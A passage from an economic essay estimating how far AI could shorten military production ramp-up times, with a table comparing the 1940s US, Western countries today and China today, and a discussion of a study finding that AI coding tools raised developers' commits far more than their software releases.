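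Weapons were simpler too. An engineer can fix a 1942 truck with hand tools, but a modern submarine contains a reactor and depends on about 27,000 suppliers. The added complexity lengthens both the steps AI is good at, such as design, and those it is bad at, such as testing and certification. Some certification is paperwork that people can cut without AI. Gossrow reports that the Navy reduced supplier certification time by up to 60 percent in some areas.

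We can put today's construction times into the chain to see how much the starting point matters. New factories take two years or more in most Western countries, and in the table we also assume an 18-month ramp-up there because workers would be harder to find. For China, we assume plants take 8 months to build and the other stages take as long as they did in the 1940s.

| Starting conditions | Without AI | Planning only | Also directing crews |
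|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1940–43 | 36 months | 22.6 | 15 |
| Western country today | 54 months | 35.2 | 23 |
| China today | 32 months | 19.4 | 13 |

On these assumptions, a Western country with AI planners would take almost exactly as long as the United States took in the 1940s. China would be faster both with and without AI, but its builders have probably already removed much of the waste that AI would remove elsewhere. If AI did not shorten China's 8 months of construction at all, the country's total with AI-directed crews would be 17 months instead of 13.

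### What happened when AI sped up coding

Software developers have used AI more than almost any other profession, so their work shows what can happen when AI speeds up one part of a process. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who began using AI with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used all three kinds of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, made about 180 percent more commits (saved batches of changes). They worked on about 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more finished versions.

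Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model like Jones and Tonetti's, in which extra code makes up poorly for missing review. They put the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 0.25, close to the 0.2 in Jones and Tonetti's model. If the effort at the next step stays fixed, then even unlimited output from the earlier step raises output there only by a factor of

(1 − θ)^(σ/(σ − 1))

where θ is the percentage gain in the next step's output from 1 percent more of the earlier step's. If θ is 0.5, unlimited code raises output at the next step by just 26 percent. If θ is 0.9, output a little more than doubles.

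The study was not a randomized experiment, and people may start using AI when they are about to be busy anyway. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by looking at two tools without AI. One had no lasting effect on coding activity, and the other raised it by about 23 percent, so this probably explains only a small part of the 180 percent. The gap between coding and releases is also somewhat smaller than in the headline figures, because the 180 percent includes work by agents that act alone, and Demirer and colleagues could not measure how those agents affected releases. Without them, coding activity rose by about 140 percent, against the same 30 percent for releases.

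Factories also have steps that depend on each other, so the study supports the idea that very fast design would speed up production much less, though it does not show how much less. Demirer and colleagues warn that their figures may not apply outside software. Factories could gain less than software firms because their late steps are mostly physical, while the late steps in software are mostly reviewing and deciding, which better AI might take over soon. But demand could make factories' gains larger, because new apps often failed to find users, while a government that orders missiles will take every one that works.

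The study also counted releases, not how long each one took. Roughly, if AI sped up the whole wartime chain only as much as it raised releases, the 36 months would become about 28, close to the slow end of the 22 to 29 months estimated from the wartime ranges. The coding tools were still improving during the study, and the gains from one of them rose sharply after a better model came out, so later versions might also raise releases more.
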